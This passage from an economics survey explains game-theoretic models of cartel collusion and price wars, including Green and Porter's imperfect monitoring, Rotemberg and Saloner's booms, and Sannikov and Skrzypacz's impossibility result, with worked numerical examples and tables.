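| Average gain over the one-shot profit | 0.0062 | 0.0083 |

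With perfect monitoring the gain would be 0.0139. If the firms produce about 9 percent more than the joint optimum, they lose little in collusive periods, more than halve the chance of a war, and raise their average gain by a third.

Porter also showed that the best total output never falls as the number of firms or the variance of the demand shocks rises, and that with very many firms it reaches the one-shot level. In the example, if the standard deviation of the shock goes back to 0.1, two firms with ten-period wars cannot sustain outputs below 0.330 each, which is almost the one-shot output of 0.333. Checking the price more often does not reliably help, because each observation then contains less information.

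The ten-period war is a poor choice here. Firms that threaten a permanent war but set the trigger at about 0.34 earn an average gain of 0.0100, because a price below that occurs by chance only once in about 280 periods. With a normally distributed shock, very low prices are far stronger evidence of cheating than moderately low ones, so a cartel does best to ignore moderately low prices and punish very low ones as harshly as it can.

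### Harsher wars

In *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986), Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti looked for the best scheme among all those that treat the firms alike, not only those with a trigger price and a war of fixed length at one-shot outputs. In the best scheme, the firms use only two outputs, one for collusion and one for war, and two sets of prices determine when they switch.

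A price war deters a firm only through the value the firm expects to lose. Firms can therefore always replace a mild punishment after moderately suspicious prices with the harshest available punishment after a narrower range of very suspicious prices. The threat stays as strong, and false alarms become less frequent or less costly. After every period, the firms should move to either the best or the worst position they can sustain, which economists call the bang-bang property. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, extended this property to firms that differ from each other and showed that, under certain conditions, every efficient equilibrium must have it. They also proved that the range of average profits firms can sustain never shrinks as they become more patient.

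A price war of ten periods at one-shot outputs does not have the bang-bang property, because halfway through it the firms are in neither the best position nor the worst. Firms can shorten a war by making it more severe. In the two-firm market, one period in which both firms produce enough to drive the price to zero costs each firm as much as nine periods at one-shot outputs.

But a firm that is supposed to flood the market has reason to hold back, since it would lose less by producing less. If the demand shock hides its output, the other firms have to judge from the price whether everyone took part, and a high price suggests that someone held back. The firms return to collusion when the price is low enough and otherwise continue the war, so chance determines how long the war lasts.

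Harsher punishment does not help in every market. In the price-setting example, a firm's sales are either normal or zero, so there is no stronger signal for which the firms could reserve a harsh punishment. A war must cost each firm at least M/2 in present value, whatever form it takes, and wars start in a fraction a of collusive periods. Each firm's average profit per period is then at most (1 − 2a)M/2, compared with (1 − a)M/2 without wars. The loss is at least 11 percent when a is 0.1 and 33 percent when a is 0.25. Because a war has to last a whole number of periods, the actual losses are slightly larger, at 15 percent with two-period wars in the first case and 38 percent with three-period wars in the second.

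All these schemes lose profit because a price war hurts every firm. *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, by Demougin and Fishman, changes the model so that the firms sell different products, each with its own price, and can compensate each other. Under a technical condition, they can then reach the efficient outcome, because several prices can indicate which firm probably overproduced and payments between firms leave total profit unchanged. Green and Porter's firms see only one price, so they can suspect cheating but can't tell which firm did it.

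The kind of information hidden from firms matters as much as the amount. In *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002) studied firms that see each other's prices but not each other's costs, which change at random. A firm could cut its price and claim that its costs had fallen. In many cases, patient firms do best to agree on one fixed price, whatever their costs. No firm then has an excuse for a low price, and price wars do not occur.

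### Would the firms call off the war?

Firms are more tempted here than in the basic model to renegotiate rather than carry out a costly punishment, because they know that nobody cheated and so have no one to be angry with.

Suppose that the firms in the price-setting example call off a war with some probability when one is due, and otherwise fight forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a = 0.1, cheating is still unprofitable as long as they call off no more than 86 percent of wars, so calling one off occasionally does little damage. But firms that reason like those in the model would call off every war, and the threat can be restored only if something keeps them from agreeing to do so.

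Antitrust law might prevent firms from agreeing to call off a price war. McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, argued that firms may benefit from a law, such as the American Sherman Act, that makes meeting to discuss prices somewhat costly. In the example with two-period wars, setting up the cartel is worth 3.8 periods' monopoly profit to each firm, while calling off a war that is about to start is worth only 0.73. If the expected penalty for a meeting lies between these two values, the firms will meet once to form the cartel but not again to call off a war. McCutcheon thought this could also explain why legislators chose such small penalties.

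Her explanation works only if meetings are rare. Members of many prosecuted cartels met regularly for years, so one more meeting to call off a price war would have added little to their risk.

Others have questioned whether renegotiation does much harm to collusion. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole modeled two firms that take turns setting prices both can see, and found that the monopoly price can survive renegotiation. In Nilssen's numerical version, if one firm cuts its price to 1/3, the other cuts to 1/6, and each then waits for the other to restore the monopoly price of 1/2. The firm that raises its price gives up sales for a while to end the war. Unlike Green and Porter's cartel, these firms do not have to punish anyone for bad luck, so the result offers that cartel little help.

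Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested the objection in the laboratory. Their subjects played a game in which cooperation makes sense only if players expect cheating to be punished. Credible threats made before play helped them collude the most, and being able to renegotiate also helped, contrary to some theories. Perhaps people who can talk after an incident complain and repeat their threats instead of simply forgiving. If so, models in which firms care only about future profit exaggerate how much renegotiation undermines collusion.

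### Cartels in which members do cheat

The other main objection is that members of real cartels cheat on purpose. Bernheim and Madsen (2014), in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels*, point out that Green and Porter explain punishment but not deliberate cheating. They add that in models like Green and Porter's, detected cheating would certainly be punished, though in practice it often is not. They cite a survey by Marshall and colleagues of 22 European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2005, which classified nine cartels as "discordant", with frequent bargaining problems and cheating, and only six as running smoothly throughout. The real proportion of troubled cartels is probably higher, since an ineffective cartel is less likely to be investigated.

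The producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, spent many of their meetings in 1993 and 1994 discussing the gap between their target and actual prices in Europe. They blamed traders and exchange rates, and eventually each other. They responded by briefly halting sales to push the price back up, and Bernheim and Madsen found no sign that they punished anyone. After repeated complaints about undercutting, producers of nucleotides, a group of flavour enhancers, set a new price and urged everyone to respect it. American sugar refiners in the 1920s apologised when other refiners discovered their secret discounts, stopped giving them, and then invented new ones. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, concluded from notes of the refiners' weekly meetings that the formal theory of collusion was deficient.

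One defense of Green and Porter's model is that salespeople who do not know about the cartel cut prices to earn commissions. Other firms cannot tell these cuts from deliberate cheating, so they must sometimes punish them. Bernheim and Madsen accept that this could explain unintended price cuts, but it does not fit the many cases in which managers themselves were responsible for the cuts and the other firms did not retaliate.

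In their own model, each of two firms has a home market where it can produce more cheaply than its rival. To bid for a customer, a firm has to pay a fixed cost, for example to run a local office or prepare an offer. The ideal agreement would give each firm its home market at the monopoly price. Firms can sustain this agreement if they are patient enough, and the interesting case is when they are not.

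Suppose each market has one customer, who will pay up to 10. Production costs 2 for the home firm and 3 for its rival, and each bid costs 1. Under the ideal agreement each firm earns 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 per period, and without collusion it earns 1. By Bernheim and Madsen's formula, the ideal agreement requires a discount factor of at least 6/13, or about 0.46. With a discount factor of 0.4, each firm can earn at most 3 per period.

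To earn 3, the firms treat a price of 6 as the floor. A firm that keeps to the agreement has a value of 3/(1 − 0.4) = 5. If it bid just under 6 for its rival's customer, it would earn an extra 2, for a total of 5 in that period, and then face a price war that would reduce the value of its future to zero. The war lasts one period, in which both firms bid for both customers, the winning price is 2, and each firm loses 2. During the war, the return to collusion is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, just enough to offset that loss and make the firms take part.

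The firms cannot each serve only their home customers and charge 6, however. With no rival bidding, a firm would raise its price to 10, and the cartel cannot use punishment to prevent this because it already needs its harshest punishment to deter undercutting. The threat of rival bids has to keep the home firm's price down instead. In this example's equilibrium, the rival bids for the home firm's customer half the time, always at a price between 6 and 10. The home firm charges 6 two-thirds of the time, 10 one time in seven, and something in between otherwise.

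The rival therefore wins the customer in about 12 percent of periods, and nobody punishes it, since it bid above the floor. The home firm earns 3 on average whichever price it charges, because it wins less often at a higher price. The rival only breaks even on its bids for the customer. Customers pay 6.62 on average, more than if the firms had divided the market at a price of 6, so they don't benefit from the apparent competition.

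To an outsider this looks like unpunished cheating, and lawyers for accused companies have used such evidence to argue that their clients' cartels did not work. In the lysine case, the defence told the jury that the American producer Archer Daniels Midland had stolen customers and undercut its competitors. If Bernheim and Madsen are right, a cartel can be effective even when price cuts go unpunished. Madsen told the American Economic Association that regulators should take a broader view of what collusion can look like.

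The theory is less convincing as an account of secret cheating. Its firms always know what the others charged. Raids above the floor are part of the arrangement, so they are not cheating under this report's definition, and no firm goes below the floor in equilibrium. Neither this model nor Green and Porter's includes a manager who breaks a promise and hopes nobody will notice, as the sugar refiners did.

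The theory also requires impatient firms. With two firms, ideal collusion works if the discount factor is above a threshold that is always below 1/2, and few solvent businesses that could react within months would be impatient enough to fall short of it. The theory is more plausible when the cartel has more members or detection is slower. If the example had ten firms, each with its own home market, and the same threat of losing all future profit, the threshold would be about 0.89.

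Bernheim and Madsen suggest a test of their explanation but do not carry it out. If the explanation is right, a cartel should be less likely to retaliate when one member takes another's customer at a higher price.

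## Rotemberg and Saloner: why cheating tempts most in booms

Green and Porter's price wars follow a fall in demand that the firms cannot see. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied a cartel whose members can see both the state of demand and each other's prices. They found that such a cartel may still have to charge less than the monopoly price, and that this happens when demand is highest.

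### The gain from cheating grows with demand, but the threat does not

The firms set prices, as in Bertrand's version of the basic model, but demand now changes from one period to the next, and its level in one period does not help predict its level in later ones. At the start of each period, all firms learn how strong demand is. They then set their prices simultaneously, and afterwards each firm sees what the others charged.

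If one firm cheats, all of them price at cost from then on and earn no profit. Because the firms have no signals to misread, they can't start this price war by mistake, so they can make the threat as harsh as they like.

Suppose N firms share an industry profit of Π. Each earns Π/N, and a firm that shaves its price takes almost all of Π, so it gains (N − 1)Π/N. What it loses is its share of all future collusive profit. Call this K. Because the future looks the same whatever today's demand, K is the same in a boom as in a slump. Cheating does not pay if

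Π ≤ K × N/(N − 1).

The right side is a fixed ceiling on the industry's profit in any one period. When demand is weak, the monopoly profit lies below the ceiling and the firms charge the monopoly price. In a strong enough boom, the monopoly profit would exceed the ceiling, so the firms agree on a lower price that brings their profit down to it. A price above the monopoly level would also reduce profit, but a cheating firm could undercut it and collect the full monopoly profit. In still stronger booms the firms must set even lower prices, because they have more buyers but can earn only the same total profit.

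The members keep to their agreement throughout, and the agreement sets a lower price for booms. This is therefore not a price war in the sense used so far, despite the article's title.

### A worked example

Two firms have no costs and face a demand of a − p at price p, where a is 2 in a slump and 2.83 in a boom. The two states are equally likely. The monopoly price is a/2, which is 1.00 in the slump and 1.41 in the boom. At these prices the industry's profit is 1 in the slump and 2 in the boom.

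If the firms charge the monopoly price in both states, each earns 0.75 per period on average. A firm that cheats in a boom gains 1 and loses 0.75 × δ/(1 − δ) in future profit. The loss is at least as large as the gain if δ is 4/7 (about 0.57) or more. If demand never changed, a δ of 1/2 would be enough.

Now let δ be 0.55. The future is worth 0.92 to each firm, which is less than the gain of 1, so the firms have to accept less in a boom. Cutting the industry's boom profit from 2 to 1.83 looks sufficient, because the gain from cheating falls to 0.92. But lower profit in booms also makes the future less valuable, so the firms have to cut again. If x is the boom profit, the gain x/2 equals the future loss when

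x/2 = [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 + x)/4, which gives x = δ/(2 − 3δ).

At δ = 0.55, x is 1.57. The firms charge 1.00 in the slump and about 0.76 in the boom, when they sell twice as much. Their average profit is 14 percent lower than under full collusion.

| Discount factor | Industry profit in a boom | Boom price (slump price is 1.00) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.52 | 1.18 | 0.51 |
| 0.55 | 1.57 | 0.76 |
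| 0.57 | 1.97 | 1.23 |
| 4/7 or more | 2.00 | 1.41 |

The boom price of 0.57 is higher than the slump price but still below the monopoly price. As Tirole stresses, the theory predicts that prices in booms are closer to cost than a monopolist would set them, but that they are lower than in slumps only in some cases.

The range of discount factors in the table is narrow, running only from 0.90 to 0.92 with ten firms, and few real firms are impatient enough to fall within it. The theory matters more when booms are rare and large. If one period in twenty offered ten times the usual profit, two firms would need a discount factor of at least 0.87 to keep the monopoly price in that period. This fits Tirole's remark that cartels tend to break down when a big order arrives.

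A cartel might find it too complicated to agree on a separate price for each level of demand. The working paper behind the article, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), considers firms that can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive one. They know that the monopoly price cannot hold in a boom, so they all expect competition and compete. This does look like a price war. Colluding this way is also less profitable, so the threat of ending collusion deters cheating less. In the example, with δ at 0.55, such a cartel could collude in slumps only if booms came in no more than 18 percent of periods. Rotemberg and Saloner relied on this cruder version when they claimed the American car price war of 1955 as support.

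### When firms expect the boom to last

The result depends on the assumption that today's demand does not predict tomorrow's. Under this assumption, demand will probably be lower in the period after a boom, so a firm that cheats in a boom takes a large profit now and risks a smaller one later. Rotemberg and Saloner acknowledged this, writing that if the firms knew demand would stay high, the threat of losing those future profits might be enough to sustain collusion now.

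The example has so far assumed that each state carries over to the next period with a fixed probability of 50 percent. If that probability is at least 73 percent, the firms can charge the full monopoly price in a boom when δ is 0.55.

In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (1991), Haltiwanger and Harrington replaced random demand with a regular cycle that firms can foresee. They found that the gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but that collusion is hardest in a recession, because a firm that starts a price war at that point has little profit to lose. In *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* (2003), Fabra explains the result by comparing two points in the cycle with the same demand, one on the way up and one on the way down. The gain from cheating is the same at both, but the loss is larger on the way up, because the best periods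 come next and firms discount them least.

The two-firm market shows how large the difference can be. Suppose demand follows a four-period cycle in which the industry's monopoly profit is 1, 1.9, 2 and 1.9.

| Phase | Monopoly price | δ needed to sustain it | Price if δ is 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slump | 1.00 | 0.345 | 1.00 |
| Rising | 1.38 | 0.509 | 1.38 |
| Peak | 1.41 | 0.546 | 1.19 |
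| Falling | 1.38 | 0.562 | 1.02 |

With δ at 0.55, the firms charge 1.38 when demand is rising and 1.02 when demand is at the same level but falling. The peak price is also below the monopoly price, although a δ of 0.55 would be just enough to sustain the monopoly price on its own. The firms know they will have to cut their price in the next period, so they have less to lose by cheating at the peak.

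By a boom, Haltiwanger and Harrington mean a time when demand is growing, while Rotemberg and Saloner mean a time when demand is high and, as Fabra points out, firms expect it to fall. The two articles therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest, since both find collusion hardest when demand is high and likely to fall.

Bagwell and Staiger combined the two ideas in *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997). In their model demand switches at random between phases of fast and slow growth, and temporary shocks can occur within each phase. The highest prices the cartel can sustain may move with the cycle if fast growth tends to persist, and against it if slow growth tends to follow. Bagwell and Staiger read Rotemberg and Saloner's result as describing how cartels respond to the temporary shocks, so a cartel might lower its price for an unusually busy month during a long expansion, even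 though its prices are generally higher in expansions than in recessions.

Rotemberg and Saloner also meant their theory to explain business cycles, so macroeconomists have faced the same question. *Endogenous Firm Competition and Cyclicality of Markups* (2018) argues that collusive markups follow the growth in output that firms expect. Standard models predict low markups in booms only because output in those models starts to fall back as soon as the boom begins. In the data, output usually keeps rising for a while after a shock, so collusion should be easier during that time.

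### When firms cannot serve the whole market

In the example, a firm that cheats in a boom sells twice its usual amount. A firm running at full capacity could not do that, so it may have little temptation to cheat in a boom. Rotemberg and Saloner found a mild version of this effect for firms whose costs rise with output. In their five-firm numerical example, the price first rises with demand, then falls, and rises again once demand is so strong that a cheating firm would no longer want to serve every buyer.

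Limited capacity also weakens the punishment. If rivals cannot supply the whole market, some buyers will be left for the cheating firm, so the rivals cannot drive its profit to zero. This matters most in a boom, when many buyers are left over.

Suppose each firm in the two-state example can produce at most 1 per period and punishes a cheating rival by selling its full capacity at a price of zero. The punished firm would still earn 0.84 per period in a boom, compared with 1 under collusion, and 0.25 in a slump, compared with 0.5. The temptation to cheat is now larger in the slump, where a cheat can double its sales and gain 0.5, than in the boom, where it gains 0.41. The firms therefore need a higher discount factor to sustain the monopoly price in the slump (0.71) than in the boom (0.67), which reverses Rotemberg and Saloner's prediction.

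Staiger and Wolak (1992) had shown how capacity limits can reverse Rotemberg and Saloner's result when demand is random. Fabra showed that they can also reverse Haltiwanger and Harrington's result, so that collusion is hardest when demand is growing. She notes that capacity is tight in aluminium and cement, two of the industries economists have used to test these theories. A test that ignores capacity could therefore easily appear to support the wrong theory.

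### The weaker result when firms choose quantities

If the firms choose outputs instead of prices, a cheat cannot take the whole market, and a boom has a much smaller effect. With a straight-line demand curve, the temptation to cheat still grows with demand. In the two-state example, full collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.60, compared with 9/17, or about 0.53, when demand is constant. At a discount factor of 0.55, the firms only have to lower their boom price from 1.41 to 1.37, which is still well above the slump price of 1.00. Rotemberg and Saloner's own simulation shows the same pattern, in which the price rises with demand, but by less than the monopoly price does.

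Rotemberg and Saloner also show that a boom may reduce the temptation to cheat when firms choose quantities instead of prices. Suppose the boom adds a fixed number of sales at every price, and the cartel keeps its price unchanged. To sell a given extra amount, a cheating firm must push the price down by as much as it would in a slump, but the lower price now applies to more of its units. In the example, if the firms charged 1.00 in both states, cheating would gain 0.0625 in the slump and only 0.002 in the boom.

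This can overturn the theory only if the cartel's best price stays the same when demand grows. In Rotemberg and Saloner's example, a demand curve with constant elasticity, adding a fixed amount of sales raises the best price. But the best price stays the same in a market where buyers switch to a substitute above a certain price. So the theory's clearest prediction, that prices fall in booms, holds mainly for firms that compete on price and have plenty of spare capacity.

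### Setting the theory beside Green and Porter's

| | Green and Porter | Rotemberg and Saloner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is hidden | Rivals' outputs and the state of demand | Nothing |
| What sets off low prices | A bad signal, which weak demand has caused | Strong demand, which every firm sees in advance |
| What the cartel does | Suspends the agreement for a set time | Keeps the agreement and lowers the agreed price |
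| Predicted timing | After unexpected falls in demand | In booms, above all those that firms expect to end |

Economists have often treated the two theories as rivals, because one predicts low prices after slumps and the other predicts them in booms. Rotemberg and Saloner encouraged this view by using their evidence to challenge what they called the "folklore" that price wars happen in recessions. They reinterpreted Porter's railroad data as showing price wars in years of high demand, and reported that cement prices tended to fall when the economy grew. They conceded that one can build models in which recessions cause price wars, and rejected the folklore only on the evidence.

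But the theories differ in whether firms can foresee the changes in demand, and many markets have both kinds of change. A railroad knows roughly when the lakes will freeze and stop competing ships, but not how much grain will arrive in a given week. To tell the theories apart, a researcher has to separate the demand that firms expected from the demand that surprised them, so comparing prices in good years and bad years is not enough.

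A single cartel can also behave as both theories predict. The two-state example without capacity limits can show this if we add the hidden shock from Tirole's version of Green and Porter. In 10 percent of periods, after the firms have seen whether it is a boom or a slump and set their prices, there are no buyers. The bad signal is again a period in which a firm sells nothing.

If δ is 0.9, the firms can charge the monopoly price in both states. A price war of one period is enough to deter cheating in the slump, but a bad signal in the boom has to trigger a war of two periods because the gain from cheating is twice as large. Bad luck starts the war, as in Green and Porter, but its length depends on the temptation that Rotemberg and Saloner described.

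If δ is 0.6, even a permanent war after a bad signal in a boom is too weak a threat to support the monopoly price. With that threat and a three-period war after a bad signal in a slump, the firms can charge only about 0.69 in the boom. Without the hidden shock, they would charge the monopoly price of 1.41, since 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.57. Besides adding price wars, hidden shocks make collusion less valuable, which can force a cartel to cut its boom price when its members would otherwise have been patient enough to keep it at the monopoly level.

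Rotemberg and Saloner suggested adding hidden shocks to their model but did not attempt it. They called it a "formidable task" to work out how the trigger price and the length of a war should depend on visible demand. They also left open whether price wars would be more likely when everyone expects demand to be high. In a related case, Athey and colleagues added visible changes in demand to their model of firms with private costs. In that model, impatient firms may agree to let a member lower its price when demand is high and its own costs are low, so their prices vary more in booms.

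## Why fast reactions to continuous news can make collusion impossible

The models so far take the length of a period as given. When cartel members see each other's outputs, a shorter period helps the cartel, because members can punish a cheat sooner and leave it less time to profit. Suppose the profits in the two-firm market are annual rates and interest is 10 percent a year. A cheat gains 1/64 a year until its partner responds and loses 1/72 a year afterwards, so full collusion holds if the partner can respond within about six years. If the partner takes a week to respond, the cheat gains 0.0003 and loses future profit worth 0.139, about 460 times as much.

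With a noisy signal, faster reactions can make collusion harder rather than easier. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) proved in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that, under certain conditions, faster reactions make collusion impossible.

### Two firms watching a price that never jumps

In their model, two firms make the same product at the same constant unit cost. Each firm chooses a rate of output, keeps to it for an interval of length D, and can then change it. As in Green and Porter's model, the firms see only a noisy market price.

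The noise follows Brownian motion, a random path that moves constantly but never jumps. The average price over an interval of D years is therefore normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ/√D, where σ is the standard deviation over a full year. Making the interval a quarter as long doubles the standard deviation.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed that as D shrinks towards zero, the highest profit the firms can sustain falls to the one-shot level. This is true even if a price war could wipe out all of a firm's future profit. No punishment could be harsher, since a firm can always produce nothing.

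### Why false alarms multiply

A firm that cheats for an interval of length D gains an amount proportional to D. The loss from a price war has an upper limit, so to deter cheating, the firms need a trigger price at which cheating raises the chance of a war by an amount that is also proportional to D. Extra output lowers the expected price by the same amount however short the interval is, but the standard deviation of the average price is σ/√D, so cheating shifts the average price by a number of standard deviations proportional to √D.

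With all constants set to 1, cheating shifts the signal by √D standard deviations and has to raise the chance of a war by D. A small shift raises that chance by about √D times the height of the normal curve at the trigger, so this height must equal √D.

If D is 0.01, the height must be 0.1, which puts the trigger 1.66 standard deviations below the average price. The price falls below the trigger by chance in 4.8 percent of intervals. There are 100 intervals per unit of time, so there are about 4.8 false alarms per unit of time. If D is 0.0001, the trigger is 2.72 standard deviations below the average. A false alarm then occurs in only 0.33 percent of intervals, but there are 10,000 intervals per unit of time, so there are about 33 false alarms.

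The firms cannot solve this problem by lowering the trigger, because they would then need a harsher war, and a firm cannot lose more than all its future profit. As the intervals get very short, the profit from colluding for one interval shrinks in proportion to D, while the chance of a false alarm shrinks hardly faster than √D, so the profit lost in wars eventually exceeds the whole benefit of colluding.

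### How fast is too fast

Sannikov and Skrzypacz give an example with the same demand as the two-firm market. Interest is 10 percent a year and σ is 0.03. If the firms can change their outputs 100 times a year, each can earn at most 1.5 percent more than the one-shot profit, compared with 12.5 percent under full collusion. Repeating the calculation for other speeds gives these upper limits:

| How often firms can change output | Most they can earn above the one-shot profit | Output of each firm at that maximum |
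| --- | --- | --- |
| Once a decade | 11.7% | 0.25 |
| Once a year | 10.5% | 0.26 |
| Monthly | 6.9% | 0.27 |
| Weekly | 3.2% | 0.29 |
| 100 times a year | 1.5% | 0.31 |
| Daily | under 0.01% | 0.33 |

Very slow reactions also make collusion less profitable. If the firms could change their outputs only once in 30 years, the limit would fall back to about 10 percent, because a firm that cheated would keep its gains for so long. Collusion is therefore most profitable at some intermediate speed. Economists have since tested this prediction in the laboratory.

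The speed at which collusion fails depends on the noise, which is large in this example. The average price over one day has a standard deviation of 0.57, while the monopoly price is 0.50. If σ were a tenth as large, firms that moved daily could still earn up to about 10 percent more than the one-shot profit, and that gain would nearly vanish only when they moved about every 15 minutes. The theorem proves that collusion fails at some speed, but not that any particular industry has reached it.

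Prices in this model can also become negative over short intervals, so Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied a second version, in which the price moves gradually towards a level set by total output. In this version, an observer can tell from the price at almost any moment whether the firms are colluding, but collusion still fails when the firms can react fast enough. They have to discourage overproduction in each short interval, and overproducing for an interval of length D moves the price in proportion to D, while noise moves it in proportion to √D.

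### Why the firms cannot agree to look less often

Since longer intervals give better information, firms that can react daily might agree to act as if they could react only once a month. They would keep their outputs fixed, ignore the daily prices, and judge each other by the monthly average.

Neither firm would keep to this agreement. If the price has been high in the first half of the month, a war is unlikely, so each firm can safely produce more. If the price has been low, each firm wants to produce less, to lift the monthly average back above the trigger. Being able to adjust output later makes overproducing in the first half less risky. Each firm also expects its partner to cut output if the price is low, so it would bear only part of the cost of averting a war that its own overproduction had made more likely. Sannikov and Skrzypacz regard this ability to shift costs onto the partner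 as the main reason collusion fails. A single decision maker, who has no partner, would only benefit from being able to react sooner.

If the firms could choose their production technology openly, they would choose one of intermediate speed, but in secret both would choose the fastest, since a firm always gains from being able to react to the latest price.

An outside source of information can make collusion possible if it reports infrequently. If an independent agency publishes an industry survey every few months, firms can ignore the daily price and base their punishments on the survey. They cannot react to the survey early because they learn nothing from it until it comes out. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that whether collusion is possible depends on the slower of the speed at which firms can act and the speed at which news arrives. An extra signal that arrives as often as the firms act,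 such as the price of a raw material they both buy, does not help when both speeds are very high.

A fixed delay in all price data also helps firms collude. They could collude for a month, compete for the next month while they wait for the figures, and then decide whether to collude again. They would collude at most half the time but earn more than the one-shot profit.

### Why payments between the firms do not help

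Payments from the cheating firm to its partner would avoid the waste of a price war, but the firms cannot tell from the market price who cheated. Any price-based payment that discourages one firm from overproducing therefore encourages the other to overproduce.

Suppose each firm in the two-firm market produces 1/4. Either firm could then raise its profit by expanding output slightly, at a rate of 0.25 per unit. The firms could agree that firm 1 pays firm 2 an amount equal to 0.25 times any fall in the price. Firm 1 would then gain nothing from expanding, but firm 2 would gain at a rate of 0.50, because it would also collect the payment. A payment rule can divide the temptation differently between the firms, but the total remains 0.50.

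When the two firms' outputs add up to Q, their temptations to expand add up to 2 − 3Q. Payments between the firms cancel out of this sum, so payments alone can remove both temptations only if 2 − 3Q is zero, which makes total output 2/3, the one-shot level. To keep output below that level, the firms have to destroy some profit, and false alarms would make them destroy more than they gain from the lower output.

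Taking turns fails for a similar reason. Suppose one firm produces the monopoly output while the other produces nothing, and the idle firm has to wait longer for its turn if the price is low. This discourages the idle firm from producing in secret, but it encourages the active firm to overproduce, since a low price extends its turn.

### When collusion can survive

Capacity limits can remove the active firm's temptation. Suppose neither firm can produce more than 1/2, the monopoly output. The firms take turns producing 1/2, and the active firm pays the idle firm half the market price, which is all the active firm earns if it produces 1/2.

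If the idle firm secretly produced q, the price would average 1/2 − q, and its sales revenue plus the payment would average (1/2 + q)(1/2 − q) = 1/4 − q², so it does best to produce nothing. If the active firm produces q, it keeps an average of (q − 1/2)(1 − q) after the payment, which is zero at q = 1/2 and negative below that. It would keep 1/16 at an output of 3/4, but it lacks the capacity to produce that much. Each firm earns an average of 1/4 in every other interval, so the scheme achieves full collusion.

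The firms can enforce the payments without a court if they cap the amounts after extreme prices, because a firm that refused to pay would lose its share of all future collusion. But Sannikov and Skrzypacz found that the payments must be in money when intervals are short, because promises of longer turns later are not enough.

Fines paid to an outsider also work, but only if there is no limit on their size. Each firm could promise to pay a third party an enormous sum if the price fell to an extremely low level. The larger the fine, the lower the firms can set the price that triggers it, and the less they expect to pay because of chance drops in price.

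The required fines quickly become unrealistically large. In the example with 100 moves a year, a fine equal to about a million years of a firm's collusive profit would keep both firms at 1/4, but fines triggered by chance would still take seven-eighths of the gain from collusion. If each firm can pay no more than it owns, profits again fall to the one-shot level as the intervals between moves shrink.

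A signal that shows which firm cheated is a more practical remedy, because it lets firms use payments or punish one member alone. In *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2004), prices are secret but everyone sees each firm's sales. Collusion is impossible if a suspicious result brings the same punishment on every firm, but possible if the punishment differs between firms. The lysine producers moved in this direction when they began to collect each company's sales figures. Firms with different products may also be able to tell whose output has risen, though Sannikov and Skrzypacz expect little benefit if the products are close substitutes.

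### Sudden news

Sixteen years before the impossibility result, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguished between a lower interest rate, a shorter period between decisions, and a shorter delay before partners receive accumulated information. These changes have the same effect when partners see each other's actions, but their effects differ when monitoring is imperfect. In their model, news comes as sudden events at random times, and the kind of event determines whether fast-moving partners can cooperate.

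Suppose an event such as a breakdown happens once a year on average if both partners cooperate and twice a year if one cheats, and the partners punish after every breakdown. In a short interval of D years, the chance of a breakdown is about D under cooperation and 2D under cheating. Cheating during the interval therefore raises the chance of punishment by about D. However short the interval, cooperating partners face an average of one false alarm a year.

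Now suppose the event is good news, such as a breakthrough, that happens on average twice a year if both partners cooperate and once a year if one cheats. The partners can punish only the absence of a breakthrough. In an interval of 0.01 years, nothing happens 98 percent of the time when both cooperate and 99 percent when one cheats. To raise the cheat's chance of punishment by D, the partners would have to punish almost every time nothing happened.

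The table compares the two kinds of event with the continuous noise from before. In each case, cheating has to raise the chance of punishment by D.

| Decisions a year | False alarms a year, sudden bad news | Continuous noise | Sudden good news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 4.8 | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 12 | about 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 33 | about 10,000 |

With bad news, partners can therefore sustain some cooperation however quickly they react, although false alarms still make it less profitable than full cooperation. With good news and short intervals, they cannot cooperate at all if every punishment hits them equally, even if they are extremely patient. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that schemes that treat the partners differently might still sustain some cooperation.

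Pearce and colleagues also found that partners can gain from receiving their news late and in batches. If they see a block of reports at once, they can reserve punishment for blocks in which every report is bad, which rarely happens by chance. This fails if the reports arrive one by one, because a partner who has seen one good report knows it can cheat for the rest of the block without being punished.

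### Speed and patience

A shorter interval and a lower interest rate both raise the discount factor. That is their only effect in the basic model, but with continuous noise they have opposite effects on collusion. For a fixed interval, Sannikov and Skrzypacz found that firms approach full collusion as the interest rate falls to zero, because more patient firms have more to lose and can set the trigger further into the tail of the normal curve, where a low price is strong evidence of cheating. The improvement is slow. With 100 moves a year in the example, cutting the interest rate from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the limit on extra profit only from 1.5 to 2.1 percent.

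Some signals have no such tail. In 1986, Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin published an example of a partnership that stays inefficient however patient the partners are. In each period their project succeeds or fails, with a probability that depends on the partners' total effort.

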